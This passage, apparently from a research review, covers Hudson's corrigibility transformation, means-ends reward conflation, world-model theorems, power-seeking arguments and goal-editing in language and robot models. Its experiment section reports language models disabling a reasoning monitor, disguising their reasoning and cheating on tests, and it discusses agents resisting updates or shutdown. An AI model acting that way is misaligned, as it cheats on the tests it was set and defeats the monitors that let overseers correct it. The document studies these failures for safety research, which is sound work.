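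1. The designer lets the agent refuse any update at no cost. The agent then has no reason to pay for another way of avoiding updates, such as a detour.
2. For each action, the agent estimates its long-run value under the original goal if it took that action and refused updates.
3. The agent receives this estimate as an immediate reward, whether or not it refuses. Its discount factor is set to 0, so later rewards do not count.
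4. Accepting updates earns a small bonus, δ.

The new reward for taking action a in state s is therefore

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ, and R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse).

For the office robot, the short route is worth 10 if it refuses the new weights and 10 + δ if it accepts them, while the detour is worth 8 or 8 + δ. The robot therefore does best by taking the short route and accepting. It still plans ahead, because Q includes the long-run consequences of each action. But it receives its reward when it selects the action, so later changes to its goal can't affect that reward.

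Successor features seem well suited to the second part, though Hudson does not discuss them and instead estimates Q with a neural network trained alongside the policy. The transformation needs the value of an action if the agent keeps pursuing its present goal. Predictions under a fixed policy supply this directly, as ψ(s, a, refuse) · w, although their dependence on one policy is a weakness elsewhere. After a correction, the designer could insert the new weights and apply the same formula, provided the agent had predictions for a policy suited to those weights. Any errors in ψ would become errors in the reward.

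Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the agent loses nothing under the original goal before the first update request. No other corrigible goal does better when judged by the original goal. The proof covers goals that assign no value to their own preservation, and it assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not its goal.

The method discourages an agent from blocking updates only when doing so would reduce its reward. The agent may still block updates as a side effect, or do serious damage before anyone asks for a change. Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents, but the designer must then know which actions would create an agent that resists correction.

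Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable two kinds of shutdown tile but was meant to disable only the kind that did not belong to a designated channel. An agent with the transformed goal usually behaved this way. Agents that received extra rewards for updates, or that the designer had forced to accept them, almost never did.

In the other, the agent collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision updated it to a policy that avoided unripe fruit. In terms of successor features, the update would make the weight on unripe fruit negative. The transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour, and large rewards for updates came almost as close. But with large rewards, agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went after supervised fruit to get updated.

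In a further experiment, three language models received the transformed goal in their instructions, without any training. They had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat.

| | Original goal, monitor can be disabled | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
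| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Cheated on the tests | 87.0% | 92.2% |

The models stopped resisting correction but kept cheating. This is the method's intended result, because their original goal was to pass the tests, and accepting correction could not improve that goal until someone supplied a better one, which nobody had done.

### When the new weights reward a means

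Even if the agent accepts whatever weights it receives, someone has to choose them, often by fitting them to people's judgements. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how this can go wrong. In its opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

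In their terms, a learned reward "conflates" reward and value if it is a mixture

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value,

apart from a change of scale and an added constant. The number β measures how much of the value has leaked into the reward.

The formal example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the means −1, and the end a large reward, M. From the common state, an agent that tries to move reaches the means with only a small probability, ε, on each step. From the means, it can stay or move on to the end. The end always leads back to the common state. The agent's objective is to maximize its average reward per step, so it should keep moving and accept the negative reward at the means.

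Let M be 100 and ε be 1/98. Each round then takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the common state, and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.99 per step. The true weights on the three states are (0, −1, 100). Their values are about (0, 97, 99), with the means valued nearly as highly as the end because it is only one step away. Mixing in 3% of these values changes the weights to about (0, 1.9, 100).

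| Behaviour | Time in common state, means, end | Average reward, true weights | Average reward, mixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Stay at the means | 0%, 100%, 0% | −1 | 1.9 |

With the mixed weights, the agent moves to the means and stays there forever, the worst possible outcome under the true weights. With these numbers, a mixture of just over 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any mixture, however small, has this effect when M is large enough and ε small enough, as long as the mixture does not shrink to zero.

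Each average in the table is calculated by multiplying the share of time spent in each state by that state's weight and adding the results. This is the undiscounted version of multiplying a row of the successor representation by the rewards. The visit predictions are correct in both columns, so an agent with perfect successor features would make the same mistake.

The example depends on the high-reward state being hard to revisit and on a state with low reward but high value being easy to stay in. The authors expect the problem in many realistic environments that share these properties, but their theorem covers only the three-state case.

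A standard way of learning rewards can easily conflate means with ends. People choose between pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and the method assumes they compare only the rewards within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues study people who also consider where each stretch leads. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. A designer who replaces an agent's weights with weights learned this way may therefore just replace one means mistaken for an end with another.

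Successor features might help to separate the two. If a person judges a stretch of behaviour by its rewards plus the value of its final state, both parts depend on the same weights, w. The rewards are the sum of the observed features times w, and the value is ψ · w for the final state. A designer could fit w using both parts instead of the rewards alone. This is a conjecture, and it would work only if ψ described the future that the person had in mind. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example even slightly imperfect separation causes the failure.

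### Flexible agents and knowledge of the world

An agent that can pursue many goals may need to know a lot about its environment, whether or not it stores its goal separately. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal as an input and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a state, either at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be to achieve a sequence of up to n of these simple goals in order, or to achieve either of two such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to fix a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault.

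The agent need not be perfect. For every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is now its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine every transition probability P in the environment to within

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The error in the estimated probability is at most 0.071 for a transition with probability 0.5, 101 subgoals and a failure rate of 1%. The proof works by giving the agent goals it can meet in either of two ways. The agent's choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these choices narrow down the transition's probability.

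The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed dynamics, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and choose deterministically. For rare transitions, the bound is loose relative to their probability, so an imperfect agent may know little about them. A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

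In the title, "contain" means only that a procedure can recover a one-step model from the agent's choices. The agent may not store that model separately or use it to plan.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent that acts only on the current state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition.

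Suppose a push opens a door 73% of the time, and the agent will push it nine times. The tester lets the agent choose between two goals, exactly r openings or exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers the larger number whenever (r + 1)/10 is below 0.73, so it prefers seven openings to both six and eight. From these two preferences, the tester can infer that the probability that a push opens the door is between 0.7 and 0.8.

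For transitions that pass their test, Lu and colleagues prove that the estimate is wrong by at most

[1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P)] / (1 − 2δ).

With the same numbers as before, this is less than 0.008. But the tester must already know the true probability to certify a transition, so the method is useful for checking an agent's knowledge but not for learning about an unfamiliar environment. Before giving an agent a new goal, a designer could use the method to check the few transitions that goal depends on.

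Most agents with successor features probably fall outside these theorems. A goal such as "exactly seven openings" depends on the past, so features without a memory can't represent it. An agent with a short list of features can pursue a narrower range of goals, so it needs less knowledge of the world. It may respond correctly to every setting of the reward weights w without encoding enough information to reconstruct the dynamics.

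*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a drawback of flexibility. In the paper, a way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its parameters turns any choice from the first set into a choice from the second. Suppose the character in the video game *Pac-Man* can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 assigned in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. More goals favour staying alive because it leaves more outcomes open.

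Turner and Tadepalli prove that this kind of counting argument applies to any retargetable way of making decisions, including some that learn by trial and error, even if the agent is not optimal. By "power" they mean roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes.

Changing the reward weights can redirect an agent only to outcomes it can reach. In one example, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* has a weight for each of four kinds of item. A capable agent that stays in the first room for a key will go to another room for a sword if the weights of keys and swords are swapped. A deep Q-network can't be redirected in this way, because it never learns to leave the first room.

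An agent that responds well to any reward weights w is highly retargetable. Most rearrangements of its weights should therefore lead it to avoid shutdown if shutdown would close off many outcomes that its features can distinguish. By this reasoning, the flexibility that makes a goal easy to replace can also give the agent a reason to prevent the replacement. Hudson's transformation is meant to remove that reason.

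The argument counts rearrangements of the parameters but does not measure how likely each one is. Designers do not choose weights at random, and they may choose one of the exceptions. Turner and Tadepalli also do not see how to apply their theorem to infinite environments that the agent only partly observes.

### Successor-like codes in language models

A large language model has no labelled list of reward weights to edit. It learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and anything it stores about goals or future states is somewhere in its internal activity. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such information in Llama 3 70B. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break the model's activity into components of which only a few are active at once, and compared these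 components with the quantities a reinforcement learning agent would compute.

In one task, the model read a list of 401 names generated by a random walk on a graph with three clusters of five nodes. The highest correlation between any component and the successor representation (SR) was 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the table of one-step transitions. The gap was larger for the error signals, where the highest correlation was 0.60 with the TD error for learning the SR and 0.18 with a measure of how surprising each step was under a one-step model.

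Demircan and colleagues then switched off the component that best matched the TD error. The model's accuracy in predicting the next name fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. Each node had about four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time. The clusters also became less distinct in the next layer, and the match with the SR weakened.

This suggests that the component helps the model learn the graph. The evidence for an SR in particular is weaker, because the SR and the transition table are closely related and the researchers picked the best match from many components. The task also had no rewards, so it could not show whether the model combines predicted visits with reward weights.

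In one task, Llama made two choices in a row and learned from the rewards. One component identified by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a Q-learning agent. Switching it off reduced Llama's reward and made its choices less like the Q-learning agent's. In a grid task, Llama predicted another agent's moves less accurately after the researchers switched off four such components. These results suggest that Llama stores action values, which combine the goal with predictions of the future. However, the SAEs were specific to each task, and all the results come from one family of models.

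Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found a small group of units from which they could predict whether a model would answer correctly. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they zeroed the 1% of units in one layer that best predicted success. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Zeroing random units left it at 74.6%. In one layer, the same intervention barely affected the recall of facts.

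Xu and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, partly because the chosen units may overlap with units that are simply very active. The intervention also made the model worse at its task without giving it a different task, so it did not replace a goal.

Other studies edited what a model had learned about its surroundings. They built on *ICLR* (2025), short for in-context learning of representations. It gave models random walks over familiar words arranged in a grid or ring, so the models had to organize the words by their place in the new graph. *Priors in Time* (2025) isolated the predictable part of a model's activity during such a walk and replaced it with the code for a different node. The model's next prediction then fitted the new position for four of nine nodes. No other code in the comparison allowed this kind of edit.

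Models use these maps inconsistently. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a model inferred a hidden 4 by 4 grid and predicted transitions it had never seen. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often cannot use a map they have formed when a later question requires it. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models represent the structure of a set of relationships, such as a family tree, separately from who occupies each place in it. This is different from separating predictions from reward.

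The most direct attempts to replace a goal involve vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Editing the Goal* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the components for a goal word in the instruction and replace them with those for another word. The model π0.5 then carried out the other instruction's task in up to 20 of 20 attempts, with no drop in its success rate. Swapping combinations of components worked in cases where swapping a single component did not.

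This resembles giving a new goal code to a network that takes the goal as an input. The edit selected a task the model could already perform on request, so it did not test a new goal. The goal may also be harder to locate than a weight vector. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) describes the goal in OpenVLA, another such model, as spread over many tokens.
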